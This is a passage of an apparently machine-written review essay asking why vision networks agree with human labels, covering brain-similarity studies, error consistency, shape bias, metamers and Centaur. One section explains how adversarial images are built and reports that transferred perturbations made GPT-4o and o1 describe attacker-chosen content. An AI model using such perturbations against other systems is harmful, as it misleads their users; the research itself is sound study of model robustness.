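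Chen and Bonner measured each component's universality by predicting it from the activity of every other network in the group, one at a time, and taking the median correlation. They then predicted it from brain scans of eight people looking at 872 photographs, and averaged the correlations over the eight. One group had 19 networks with different architectures, all trained to name ImageNet objects. Another had nine networks with the same architecture, trained on different tasks, such as naming objects, solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs and working out how far an image had been rotated.

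Most components were specific to one network, and the brain scans didn't predict them. The scans best predicted the components that appeared in nearly all the networks. The rank correlation between universality and similarity to the brain was 0.65 among the different architectures and 0.68 among the different tasks. This is partly because components that account for much of a layer's activity tend to be both universal and easier to predict. When Chen and Bonner controlled for components' rank by share of activity, the correlations fell to 0.40 and 0.32 but remained significant.

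Very few components appeared in the brain and in only some of the networks. If local filters made convolutional networks brain-like, we would expect many components to appear in the brain and the convolutional networks but not in the other networks. When Chen and Bonner reduced each network to its ten or even five most universal components, its overall similarity to the brain hardly changed, and for the trained networks it rose slightly.

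The 19 architectures included convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers both cut an image into patches, but an MLP-Mixer combines information across patches with fixed weights instead of weights that depend on the image. Both designs apply the same weights to every patch, which is part of what makes a convolutional network tolerate small shifts. The results count against the claim that brain-like features need a hierarchy of local filters, but they don't show what would happen in a network that treated every pixel separately.

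Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, compared a larger set of 162 networks. They measured how similar each network's activity was for every pair of 22,248 THINGS photographs, and summarised these similarities with 50 dimensions, such as one with high values for animals. They then gave each dimension a universality score based on how consistently it recurred in the other networks. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, so even the most widely shared dimensions didn't recur perfectly.

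To test the effect of architecture, the researchers compared the 64 networks trained to classify the standard ImageNet photographs: 34 convolutional networks, 21 transformers, six MLP-Mixers and three hybrids. Universality did not differ significantly between architectures (p = 0.33), but an effect can't be ruled out. The researchers estimated that architecture accounted for 7 per cent of the variation, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from below zero to 29 per cent. The p-value is also corrected for making five such tests. Without the correction it would be about 0.07, close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

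The clear effect came from a group of 23 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks, where the type of task accounted for an estimated 60 per cent of the variation. Networks trained to recognise objects and scenes shared the most dimensions with the others, and networks trained on tasks such as removing noise from a picture shared the fewest. The other comparisons of objectives used smaller groups, and their results were less certain. Among nine transformers from the family that Demircan and colleagues also used, the objective accounted for an estimated 38 per cent of the variation, but with so few networks this was far from significant (p = 0.43).

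Universality is also distinct from agreement with people. Across all 162 networks, a network's average universality had a correlation of 0.76 with how well it predicted people's odd-one-out choices. But among those nine transformers, the ones trained only on captions tended to have the lowest universality, although Demircan and colleagues found that caption training made networks in this family better at predicting people. Mahner and colleagues' test of whether architecture affects what networks have in common is therefore only indirect evidence about whether it affects their agreement with people.

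All the networks compared in these studies were made of many simple units in layers, so we can't tell from the results whether such layers are essential to human-like answers or irrelevant to them.

### Evidence that architecture does matter

Local filters help when training examples are limited, as Zhang and colleagues showed by comparing two networks on CIFAR-10. A convolutional network has some preferences built in that a transformer may have to learn from examples. More data can partly make up for what a design lacks. One vision transformer in Muttenthaler and colleagues' study got 77.7 per cent on ImageNet after training on the standard collection, and 83.8 per cent after training on a larger version.

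*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* describes these built-in preferences as hard-coded knowledge of how natural images are laid out in space. One way to find out how much this knowledge contributes is to test an untrained network with random weights. In *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) found that untrained convolutional networks predicted activity in the visual cortex of monkeys and people quite well if they had a great many different filters and pooled the results over space. Adding units helped much less in other architectures, or in convolutional networks with key parts removed. This is good evidence that convolution itself produces some brain-like activity.

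Chen and Bonner also tested untrained networks, and the results look less favourable to architecture as an explanation. Twenty convolutional networks with different random weights shared many components, but the brain scans predicted these much less well than they predicted those shared by trained networks. The components shared by untrained networks mostly responded to simple properties, such as a gradual change from light to dark across the picture. In the last layers of trained networks, the most universal components grouped photographs by subject, and the similarities between photographs had a correlation of 0.37 with the similarities between people's descriptions of them, compared with 0.05 for the untrained networks.

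The two results are compatible because the studies made predictions in opposite directions. Kazemian and colleagues predicted the brain from the network, so the fitting procedure could give no weight to random filters that didn't help. Chen and Bonner predicted the network from the brain, so activity in such filters lowered the network's score. They also used networks of ordinary width.

Researchers have found a similar mixture of effects in other comparisons. In *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network*, the later layers of an untrained convolutional network came progressively closer to rats' pattern of accuracy in telling apart objects that had moved, turned or changed size. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* compares networks with brain scans of babies. It says that an untrained architecture is enough to capture some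 information about objects, but that training adds an important advantage.

An untrained network gives no answers about what a picture shows, so it can't agree or disagree with people. To get answers, someone has to train at least a final layer on labelled examples. The experiments show that architecture can make some groupings easier to learn, but labels are still needed to determine which grouping counts as "chair".

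### Surveys that point in different directions

The largest survey, *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), compared 594 vision networks and 36 language models with scans of people looking at photographs. The language models received written descriptions of the photographs. At the same ImageNet accuracy, vision transformers matched the brain slightly better than convolutional networks did. Shen and colleagues suggest that letting every part of an image draw on every other part may encourage brain-like activity. The filter version predicts the opposite result. If resemblance in the filters were what mattered, convolutional networks should have done better, because their design came from the visual cortex. However, the survey covered networks that other people had trained in many different ways, and the small difference could have come from that training.

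The same survey found that more accurate vision networks matched the brain better, with a correlation of 0.53. Qian and colleagues found the opposite. They compared 43 networks trained on ImageNet with recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys, considering only activity that distinguishes one category from another. For cats and dogs, for example, they found the line through the activity patterns that best separates the two categories and measured each image's position along it. The closer an image is to the cat end, the more clearly it is represented as a cat, while images near the middle are ambiguous. They then checked whether the same images were clear or ambiguous for the monkeys and the networks.

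After a correction for noise, the correlation between the two monkeys was about 0.57. The correlation between a monkey and a network averaged only 0.29, and it was lower for the more accurate networks. Training on larger image collections didn't raise it. The result comes from just two monkeys, with 100 recorded neurons each, but it shows that the answer depends heavily on which part of the activity researchers compare. Shen and colleagues used a measure of overall similarity, which gives the most weight to whatever a network represents most strongly. *Representation Biases* explains that networks represent some features much more strongly than others, and that this can distort comparisons with brains.

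Qian and colleagues also found that networks from the same family, such as two versions of ResNet, agreed more about which images were doubtful than networks from different families did. So architecture, or something else that families share, affects how networks treat particular images, but it may not make them treat those images more like monkeys or people do.

Work on mice suggests that a network may need a design suited to the animal to match its brain well. In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* (2023), a shallow network trained without labels on blurry images predicted responses in mouse visual cortex 90 per cent as well as one mouse's responses predict another's. A deep network trained with labels on sharp images reached 56 per cent. This difference makes sense because mice have poor eyesight, but the networks also differ in depth and objective, and the comparison doesn't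 separate these effects from that of image quality.

### Learners with no layers of units

The version of the brain-similarity explanation based on layers of simple units needs a different test, using learners without such layers. Machine-learning researchers have used several kinds of these learners for decades and trained them on the same human labels as neural networks.

The simplest method is nearest-neighbour, whose training consists only of storing the training images. To label a new image, it finds the stored images that differ least from it, pixel by pixel, and copies their label. LeCun and colleagues reported in 1998 that this method misread 5.0 per cent of the test digits in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while a plain neural network with 300 hidden units misread 4.7 per cent. The nearest-neighbour method has nothing that resembles a neuron, yet it agreed with people on new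 digits from the same source almost as often as the network did.

A kernel method lets every stored example vote, with more similar examples usually counting for more. Its score for one answer is

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

where xᵢ is a training image, k measures how similar it is to the new image x, and training sets the weight αᵢ. A common choice for k is e^(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they differ more, with σ controlling how quickly. In the 1998 comparison, the best kernel method misread 0.8 per cent of the digits, the same as LeNet-5, a convolutional network. Both had extra training examples that the researchers had made by slightly distorting the originals. One could draw a kernel method as a network with one unit for every stored image, but that would stretch the idea of resembling a brain a long way.

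Tree ensembles are harder to describe as networks. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a certain pixel is darker than some threshold, and each result determines the next test. A random forest trains hundreds of trees on different samples of the examples and combines their predictions by vote. Zhou and Feng (2017) reported in *Deep Forest* that a random forest classified 96.8 per cent of MNIST's test digits correctly, slightly more than the textbook's best network with one middle layer.

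Methods that compare separate pixels do much worse on photographs. In Zhou and Feng's comparison, a random forest got about 50 per cent of CIFAR-10's test images right, close to the 52 per cent that Zhang and colleagues got with a plain layered network. A pixel-by-pixel nearest-neighbour program gets well under half right, because even a small shift of the object can change almost every pixel.

Kernel methods can overcome much of this problem if k compares small patches of the images instead of single pixels and tolerates shifts in their position. Li and colleagues reached 89 per cent on CIFAR-10 this way in *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019), about the same as the small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained. They derived their kernel from the mathematics of very wide convolutional networks, so it has the same built-in biases as those networks, but the finished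 program doesn't adjust filters layer by layer. The useful part of the design therefore seems to be how it compares images, which a program can do without simulating neurons.

These results weaken the layered-units version for agreement on fresh examples from the same source, at least for digits and small photographs. They don't settle it for harder cases. Layered networks are the leading systems for large collections of detailed photographs and have the best scores on the odd-one-out task. None of the studies above gave a random forest the odd-one-out task or tested whether its mistakes resemble people's.

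The rule-based model that Pajot and colleagues used for comparison shows that a system without units can sometimes predict people's judgements too. It describes each four-sided shape by a list of properties, such as right angles, parallel sides and sides of equal length, and measures the difference between two shapes by counting the properties that only one of them has. Its correlation with people's judgements was 0.68, higher than that of any network trained on the standard ImageNet collection. Researchers chose these properties with human perception in mind; the model didn't learn them. The result therefore shows that matching people's judgements of these shapes doesn't require layers, but not that a learner without layers would find the same properties from examples.

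### Pigeons that sort breast tissue

Animals can also learn from human labels. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images* (2015), Levenson and colleagues report training pigeons to sort microscope images of breast tissue into benign and malignant. A bird looked at an image on a touchscreen, pecked one of two coloured buttons, and got food if its choice matched the image's label. Nobody could tell the pigeons what cancer is or which parts of the tissue to look at, so they had only the examples and the food to learn from.

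The birds started at about 50 per cent accuracy, the level expected from guessing, and reached about 85 per cent after roughly two weeks. They did almost as well on images they had never seen, so they hadn't just memorised the answers. When the researchers combined the choices of several birds, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. Removing the colour from the images or compressing them made the birds somewhat less accurate, but they improved with further training.

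When Levenson and colleagues then tried breast X-rays, the pigeons learned to detect small calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer, and could find them in new images as well. But when the birds had to tell malignant masses from benign ones, which radiologists also find difficult, they learned the training images and failed on new ones, as did the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels. The pigeons' labels weren't random, though, so either they couldn't see the relevant signs or they didn't get enough examples to pick them out.

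The task had only two answers, so the pigeons' success shows less than an equal score would on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Many rules might separate the two kinds of tissue well, for instance by how crowded or irregular the dark spots look, and the birds may not have used the signs a pathologist uses. The study shows that pigeons can agree with human labels on new images of a kind they never meet in nature, but not that they find the same images difficult or see the same similarities as people do.

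Whether this result counts for or against the brain-similarity explanation depends on whether pigeon brains resemble ours in the relevant way. The ancestors of birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago, and birds have no six-layered cortex. If agreement with people required the detailed circuits of the human cortex, the pigeons should have failed on all the new images. Their success is therefore good evidence against the wiring version of the explanation, at least for a simple two-way choice.

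The evidence from pigeons is weaker against the filter version, because pigeons rely heavily on sight and their brains process what they see in several stages. In 2020 Stacho and colleagues reported that nerve fibres in the forebrains of pigeons and barn owls form a regular grid of layers and columns, somewhat like that in the mammalian cortex. A defender of the filter version could argue that birds and mammals share the features that matter, either because their common ancestor had them or because both groups evolved them separately to handle the same kinds of scenes.

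On the layered-units version of the brain-similarity explanation, the pigeon's success is expected, because its brain consists of many cells with adjustable connections. But a similarity shared by people, pigeons, convolutional networks and transformers is too general to explain much about why they would learn one rule rather than another. The explanation would also have to account for why a random forest, which has no such connections, can read handwritten digits about as well as a small network.

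## Where accurate models part from human judgement

Two judges can be right equally often and still find different items difficult. Suppose each is right on 80 of the same 100 items. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. By chance, then, they will agree on 68 per cent, where agreeing means that both are right or both are wrong. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, the formula for Cohen's kappa gives an error consistency of

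(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

These judges each make 20 errors, 12 of them on the same items, compared with 4 expected by chance. The score would be 1 if all 20 were on the same items and −0.25 if none were.

According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025), two equally accurate judges would be expected to have an error consistency score of 0.5 if one copied the other's answers on half the items and answered the rest independently.

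The score is harder to interpret when people and the model differ in accuracy. Suppose people are right on 80 per cent of items and a model on 95 per cent. Even if people also err on every item the model gets wrong, the two agree on only 85 per cent of items. Chance alone would give 77 per cent agreement, so the score can't exceed 0.35. A model that makes no errors scores 0 whichever items people get wrong. A low score for a very accurate model may therefore reflect only its higher accuracy.

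### Networks that err alike

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories, such as car and chair. On images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.331. The average between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, was 0.068.

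The networks' mistakes were much more similar to each other's than to people's. On line drawings, a 121-layer network and an 18-layer network from a different family had an error consistency of 0.793.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested CORnet-S, whose designers had used the Brain-Score ranking to make it resemble the visual cortex. Unlike the other networks, it has loops that feed activity back into earlier steps. It led the ranking at the time, but its error consistency with people was 0.066, no better than ResNet-50's. Its error consistency with ResNet-50 was 0.711. Better brain predictivity didn't bring more humanlike errors in this case, although CORnet-S has only a few features of the cortex.

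Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models on 17 kinds of altered image and collected 85,120 responses from 90 people. The best models were more accurate than people on most kinds of image. More accurate models also made errors more like people's on five kinds (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, blurred images and images with conflicting shape and texture), but not on the other twelve, which included noisy and rotated images.

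CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, came closest to people overall. To find out why, the researchers trained ResNet-50 in other ways. Training it on labels produced by CLIP didn't make it better at recognising altered images, and training it with CLIP's objective made it surprisingly bad at this. They concluded that the objective helps only with a suitable architecture. They also found that two copies of one architecture trained on very different images shared fewer errors than two different architectures trained on the same images.

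### Newer models and the uncertainty of the score

Klein and colleagues resampled the 2021 data many times to test how reliable the error consistency scores are. People remained more consistent with one another than with any model, but no model's score was clearly different from its neighbours' in the ranking. In Brain-Score's ranking by error consistency, any of the top ten models except the leader could have been the second best. With 400 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a single pair of judges is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per judge.

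In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) regrouped the 2021 images by how much each alteration reduced people's accuracy, leaving out images so degraded that people were guessing. None of the models they tested, which included convolutional networks, vision transformers and versions of CLIP, agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

Convolutional networks made more humanlike errors than vision transformers when the images were mildly altered, but less humanlike errors when the alterations were severe. If local filters made networks judge like people, convolutional networks should have made the more humanlike errors in both cases. Architecture may still affect which images are hard for a network, since models from the same family had similar profiles, but Xu and colleagues note that training may also contribute to this similarity.

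Part of the gap between models and people comes from fine detail that people can't use in a brief glance. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred images before giving them to a version of CLIP. Its error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, which halved the gap between the previous best model and people. The blur roughly matched the fine detail lost in the eye and early visual processing when someone sees an image for 200 milliseconds. The model erred more like people when it shared this property of human vision, but the researchers changed only its input.

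The previous record, 0.31, was held by Imagen, an image generator that researchers had used as a classifier. Those researchers had suggested that learning to generate images might make a model see more like people. Wolff and colleagues point out that Imagen shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail much as blurring does. The training objective may still have some effect. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) compares 11 networks whose objectives range from only classifying images to only generating them, and finds the best match with people between these extremes.

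Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than the ten people whose answers they used. Four of these, led by Claude Opus 4.6, also had errors as consistent with people's as people's were with one another's. The other 30 fell short, with a median of 78 per cent of the human level. So a model can be more accurate than people and still err on the same images as they do.

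But this was a favourable test, because silhouettes are one of the five kinds of image on which accuracy and human-like errors had already risen together. The margin of error is also wide with only eighty images. The four models' developers haven't published their architectures, so outsiders can't check whether a resemblance to the brain contributed.

### Images with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant

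Error consistency shows that two judges differ, but not what each responds to. Researchers can find that out by building images in which two cues point to different answers, as Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues did in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019). They used a program that keeps the layout of one picture but replaces its surface patterns with those of another, giving a cat an elephant's skin, for example.

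Shape bias is the proportion of answers that match an object's shape, out of all answers that match either its shape or its texture. It was about 96 per cent for people but 22 per cent for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which would usually classify an image of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

The researchers then repainted each ImageNet training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the shapes and the label but made texture useless for predicting the label. Trained on these images, the same architecture had a shape bias of 81 per cent, so the architecture did not make the original reliance on texture unavoidable. Both texture and shape predicted the labels of the original photographs, and the network had learned to rely mainly on texture, the cue that people use less.

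More recent results vary with how the models were trained. According to *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image networks still rely mostly on texture, but using language to guide their training shifts them towards shape. The version of CLIP that Wolff and colleagues tested had a shape bias of 60 per cent, which rose steadily as they increased the blur in the images.

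*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes training ResNet-50 on images that imitate how eyesight develops from infancy, when vision is blurred and less sensitive to contrast and colour. One version had a shape bias of 90 per cent, compared with 34 per cent after ordinary training. Another had a shape bias of 70 per cent and was slightly more accurate than the ordinarily trained network.

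A high shape bias doesn't mean that a model perceives shapes as people do. The measure counts only answers that match an image's shape or texture, so a network can score well even if most of its answers match neither. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models that take both images and text recognised the shapes of familiar objects much better than abstract shapes, whereas people were nearly perfect at both.

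### Small changes that alter a network's answer

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model give a wrong answer. The best-known kind is a photograph with changes too small for people to notice. To make one, a program calculates how each pixel affects the network's score for a wrong answer, then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score.

Small changes to an image can have a large combined effect because there are so many of them. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Suppose a unit multiplies each number by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If every number changes by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically altering the total by about 0.04.

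In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the network is responding to meaningless quirks. They chose a new class at random for each CIFAR-10 photograph, altered the photograph slightly until a network gave that class, and then used the new class as its label. Nearly the whole collection looked mislabelled to people, who might see a dog in a picture labelled "cat".

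A new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63 per cent of ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It could hardly have learned this from the visible objects, since the new labels were chosen without regard to them. The small changes must have contained patterns that also help to distinguish real cats from real dogs.

In published comments on the paper, one researcher found that some visible information had leaked into the labels, but too little to explain the whole result. Another, Preetum Nakkiran, built adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs. So some adversarial examples exploit real patterns and others only faults in a network.

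Developers can make a network more resistant to adversarial examples by including them in its training. Geirhos and colleagues found that the stronger this training was, the more networks relied on shape. But these networks did worse on randomly damaged images, and rotating images by 90 degrees halved their accuracy.

Newer models are still vulnerable to slightly altered images. In 2025 Zhaoyi Li and colleagues reported that such images made GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1 describe content the attacker had chosen more than 90 per cent of the time. They had worked out the alterations on openly available models, so the different models must be sensitive to some of the same patterns.

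But people also make some of the errors that machines make on attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 74 per cent of attacked images correctly. After showing people the images that had fooled it, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off at around 90 per cent, because some of the attacks had visibly changed what the small pictures showed.

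### Whether these errors are mistakes

Zhou and Firestone, in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), tested whether people can predict how a network will label an image that looks meaningless. In one experiment, they showed people patterns that a network had confidently labelled as objects. Each pattern came with two labels, the network's and another chosen at random, and people had to guess which was the network's. They were right about 74 per cent of the time.

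This shows that people can notice some of what the network responds to. They may pick "baseball" for a pattern of curved red lines because it resembles stitching, although they would never say the picture shows a baseball. A network that has to label every image can't express that difference. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore arise because people are asked what an image is, while the network has to choose whichever of its labels fits best.

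Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and ran further experiments. They found much weaker agreement, and its level depended on the images and alternative labels the experimenter chose. For some well-known kinds of adversarial image, people's choices showed no agreement with the network's. Zhou and Firestone's result is good evidence of some overlap, but it doesn't show that people can generally predict machine errors.

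Buckner asked in 2020 whether networks' responses to adversarial examples should count as mistakes. If a pattern that people can't see helps predict the label, a network that uses it may have discovered something. Buckner compares such patterns to artefacts of scientific instruments. The light of a receding star looks redder, for example, which can mislead an astronomer who doesn't understand why, but one who does can use the shift to measure the star's speed.

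Whether a model is wrong to rely on patterns people can't see depends partly on what the label records. If it records what a picture looks like, an invisible pattern can't change the correct label from dog to cat. But such a pattern could be better evidence than people's judgement of whether a tumour is malignant. The network that found signs of pain in knee X-rays may have used patterns of this kind.

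A pattern that predicts the label in ordinary photographs no longer does so when an attacker has added it. If the camera was pointed at a dog, "cat" is the wrong answer, even if the added pattern normally indicates cats.

### Images that a network treats as the same

In an adversarial example, two images look the same to people but a network classifies them differently. In 2023 Feather and colleagues tested the reverse, using pairs of images that produce nearly the same activity in a network. They recorded the activity that a natural image produces in one layer, then adjusted the pixels of a noise image until it produced almost identical activity in that layer. They called the result a model metamer, after the term for colours that look alike despite being different mixtures of light.

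If the network ignored the same differences as people, people should recognise a metamer as the original object. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises experiments in which people tried to name metamers from more than a dozen image networks, choosing among 16 classes. People could often recognise metamers built from early layers, but those from late layers looked like noise, and people did little better than guessing. The same happened with two networks that recognise spoken words.

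These results bear on Buckner's account of abstraction, in which a network and a person group objects alike because both discard the same differences. Feather and colleagues' networks discarded the differences they needed to ignore to label ordinary photographs, but they also discarded differences that matter to people.

Other networks also had trouble recognising the metamers. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) says they are about as useful as human volunteers for showing that a metamer is unrecognisable. Networks may share many errors on damaged photographs, as Geirhos's experiments showed, but each is also insensitive to some differences that other networks detect.

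Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise than any other method Feather and colleagues tried, but it didn't close the gap between human and model recognition. The result also depends on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches instead for images that differ as much as possible from the original while preserving a network's response. Other networks recognised these images far more often than late-layer metamers. A network may therefore respond to both recognisable and unrecognisable images as it does to the original, and a metamer search tends to find the unrecognisable ones.

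These follow-ups used ordinary image networks. Outside researchers can't run the standard test on closed models such as GPT-5, because building a metamer requires access to a model's internal activity.

### Accuracy and the visual cortex

Yamins and colleagues found in 2014 that more accurate networks were better at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Linsley and colleagues reported in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) that this trend had reversed, and that as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, they became worse at predicting how neurons in monkeys' IT responded to photographs. They used recordings that showed which parts of a photograph the neurons responded to, and found that the more accurate networks relied increasingly on other parts.

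Changing the training objective corrected this. Besides naming the object, a network had to rely on the parts of the image that people had marked as important. These networks predicted IT better without losing accuracy. Accuracy and brain predictivity therefore don't have to conflict, but training for accuracy alone no longer seems to improve both.

Linsley and two co-authors extended the argument in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), which found that on three benchmarks the match between networks and primate vision had levelled off or declined as accuracy approached or passed the human level. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) finds that recent multimodal models still sometimes rely on different parts of an image than people do when describing a scene.

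The evidence on brain activity is mixed. Qian and colleagues also found that more accurate networks match brain activity less well, while Shen and colleagues' survey found that they match it better. The choice of networks might explain part of the difference. If the match improves with accuracy among weak networks and declines only among the best, a survey that includes many weak networks can still find a positive correlation overall.

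### Bowers and the experiments of psychologists

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers et al., 2022) argues that researchers have been testing networks in the wrong way. Shape, texture, colour and background tend to vary together in a collection of photographs, so a network can predict people's answers or brain activity for many reasons. Psychologists instead change one feature at a time and see whether people's responses change. According to the paper, networks reproduce almost none of the results of these experiments.

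In an experiment on inductive bias by Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), people and networks saw the same examples but learned different rules for sorting unfamiliar objects into new categories. Both shape and another feature, such as the colour of a small patch, could help predict the category. People concentrated on shape and overlooked the other feature, even when it predicted the category better. Networks favoured the other feature and relied on it more as it became more reliable, even when they had already been trained to favour shape.

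In one of the many commentaries published with the article, Golan, Kriegeskorte and others replied that neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses about vision, not a single hypothesis. On this view, a failed experiment counts against one network, with its particular architecture and training, and researchers should build another. This is a reasonable defence of using networks in research. But the claim that models agree with people because they are built like brains is a specific hypothesis, so its defenders can't answer every failure by pointing to networks nobody has built yet.

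DiCarlo, Yamins and others replied that psychological theories should face the same tests as networks. Many of these theories explain one effect well but can't take a photograph as input and predict what a person will say about it. These researchers would add the psychologists' experiments to the benchmarks. That would address much of Bowers's complaint, as long as a good average score didn't hide failures on the experiments that distinguish one explanation from another.

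In their commentary *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), Linsley and Serre accept that networks often succeed by means humans don't use, and that this problem has grown as the networks have become more accurate. They attribute it mainly to how the networks learn.

Some apparent failures may also come from unfair comparisons. Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. The last small step reduced people's recognition rate by an average of 71 percentage points but the machines' by only 14, and they concluded that human vision uses features that the machines lack. But they had chosen these images because they were at the edge of what people could recognize. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) reports that the difference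 did not hold under more equal conditions, with images selected for the machine in a similar way.

The newest models still fail some of the experiments Bowers has in mind. People can keep only about 6 to 12 colours apart when judging how many groups of coloured dots a chart contains. Athreya and Malladi found no sign of this limit in any of the five families of models they tested. People can also use the way a surface's texture becomes finer with distance to judge how steeply it slants, though they make systematic errors. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports that vision-language models fail at judging slant this way.

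Whether these failures count against a model depends on what the model is for. A program that reads charts would be better without the human limit on colours, but it would then be a worse model of how people see.

### What the disagreements show about brains

A network that processed images in nearly the same way as a person should usually have trouble with the same images, follow the same cues and ignore the same differences. Most of the networks in these experiments did not, which is strong evidence that they don't process images very similarly to us.

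The experiments don't rule out that the networks differ from people because they lack the cortex's detailed circuits, as a defender of the wiring version could argue. But missing circuits weren't the cause, or at least not the whole cause, of two of those differences. ResNet-50 moved most of the way towards the human preference for shape when researchers changed only its training images, and a version of CLIP made errors more like people's when researchers blurred its input.

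The disagreements are weaker evidence against a coarse similarity, such as a shared hierarchy of local filters. Even human brains with the same general design can produce different judgements after different experience. Adults who grew up speaking only Japanese, for example, often struggle to hear the difference between the English "r" and "l". A network learns from still photographs and a list of labels, while a child moves around, handles objects and has to avoid bumping into them. The two could therefore learn to rely on different features even if they shared a general design.

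But this defence also weakens the claim that the design explains why models agree with people. ResNet-50 has the same hierarchy of local filters whether it classifies the cat with elephant-skin texture as an elephant or a cat, so this hierarchy can't explain which label it gives.

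## Other explanations: human-made data, simple rules and the structure of the world

If a network's architecture doesn't determine whether it follows texture or shape, its agreement with people may have other causes. One possible cause is that people made the training data. Networks may tend to learn simple rules, which people favour too. People and networks may also find the same patterns because those patterns exist in the world.

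### Human-made data

People shape a training set before anyone attaches a label. A photographer picks a subject, puts it near the middle of the frame and deletes the blurred shots. Whoever uploads the picture writes a caption that mentions what viewers will care about, such as the wedding, and not the number of roof tiles. Dataset builders then decide which classes to include. A language model depends on people even more, because people wrote every word it learns to predict. Hasson and colleagues argue that human behaviour ultimately governs the objectives of both FaceNet, which learns from labelled faces, and GPT-2, a language model trained on 40 gigabytes of unlabelled text.

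On this explanation, a model agrees with people on new cases because its training examples already contain human choices about what belongs together and what is worth mentioning. People also produce most of the new cases, and someone who photographs a dog for a test set will frame it much as others framed the dogs in the training set. The explanation fits well with Demircan and colleagues' experiments, in which networks trained on captions predicted people's choices best, even among networks with the same architecture.

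Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on human choices themselves. They described 160 psychology experiments in plain words and included, trial by trial, the 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 participants made. In one experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines. In another, they pick the odd one out of three named objects, such as a tablet, a fox and a vent. The researchers started from Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers. They kept these fixed, added 0.15 per cent as many new ones, and trained only the new ones to better predict what people chose.

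Centaur was tested on participants left out of its training. A model that gives probability p to the choice a person made scores −ln p, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for the models that psychologists had built for particular experiments. A model would score 0.44 if it always gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64 per cent, and 0.56 if that probability were always 57 per cent.

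Centaur also did well on some variants that weren't in its training data. When a game's spaceships were replaced with magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and the specialised model 0.61. With three slot machines instead of two, Centaur scored 0.42 and the specialised model 0.98. Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans of people playing the carpet game better than Llama's did. The two models share nearly all their architecture, so this improvement came from training on human choices.

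### What Centaur's success shows

People's choices often depend on their earlier choices. Someone who has pressed B ten times in a row will probably press it again, and a model can predict this without knowing what B stands for. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu) attributes much of Centaur's advantage to such sequences. Centaur beat the specialised models even when the prompt didn't describe the task.

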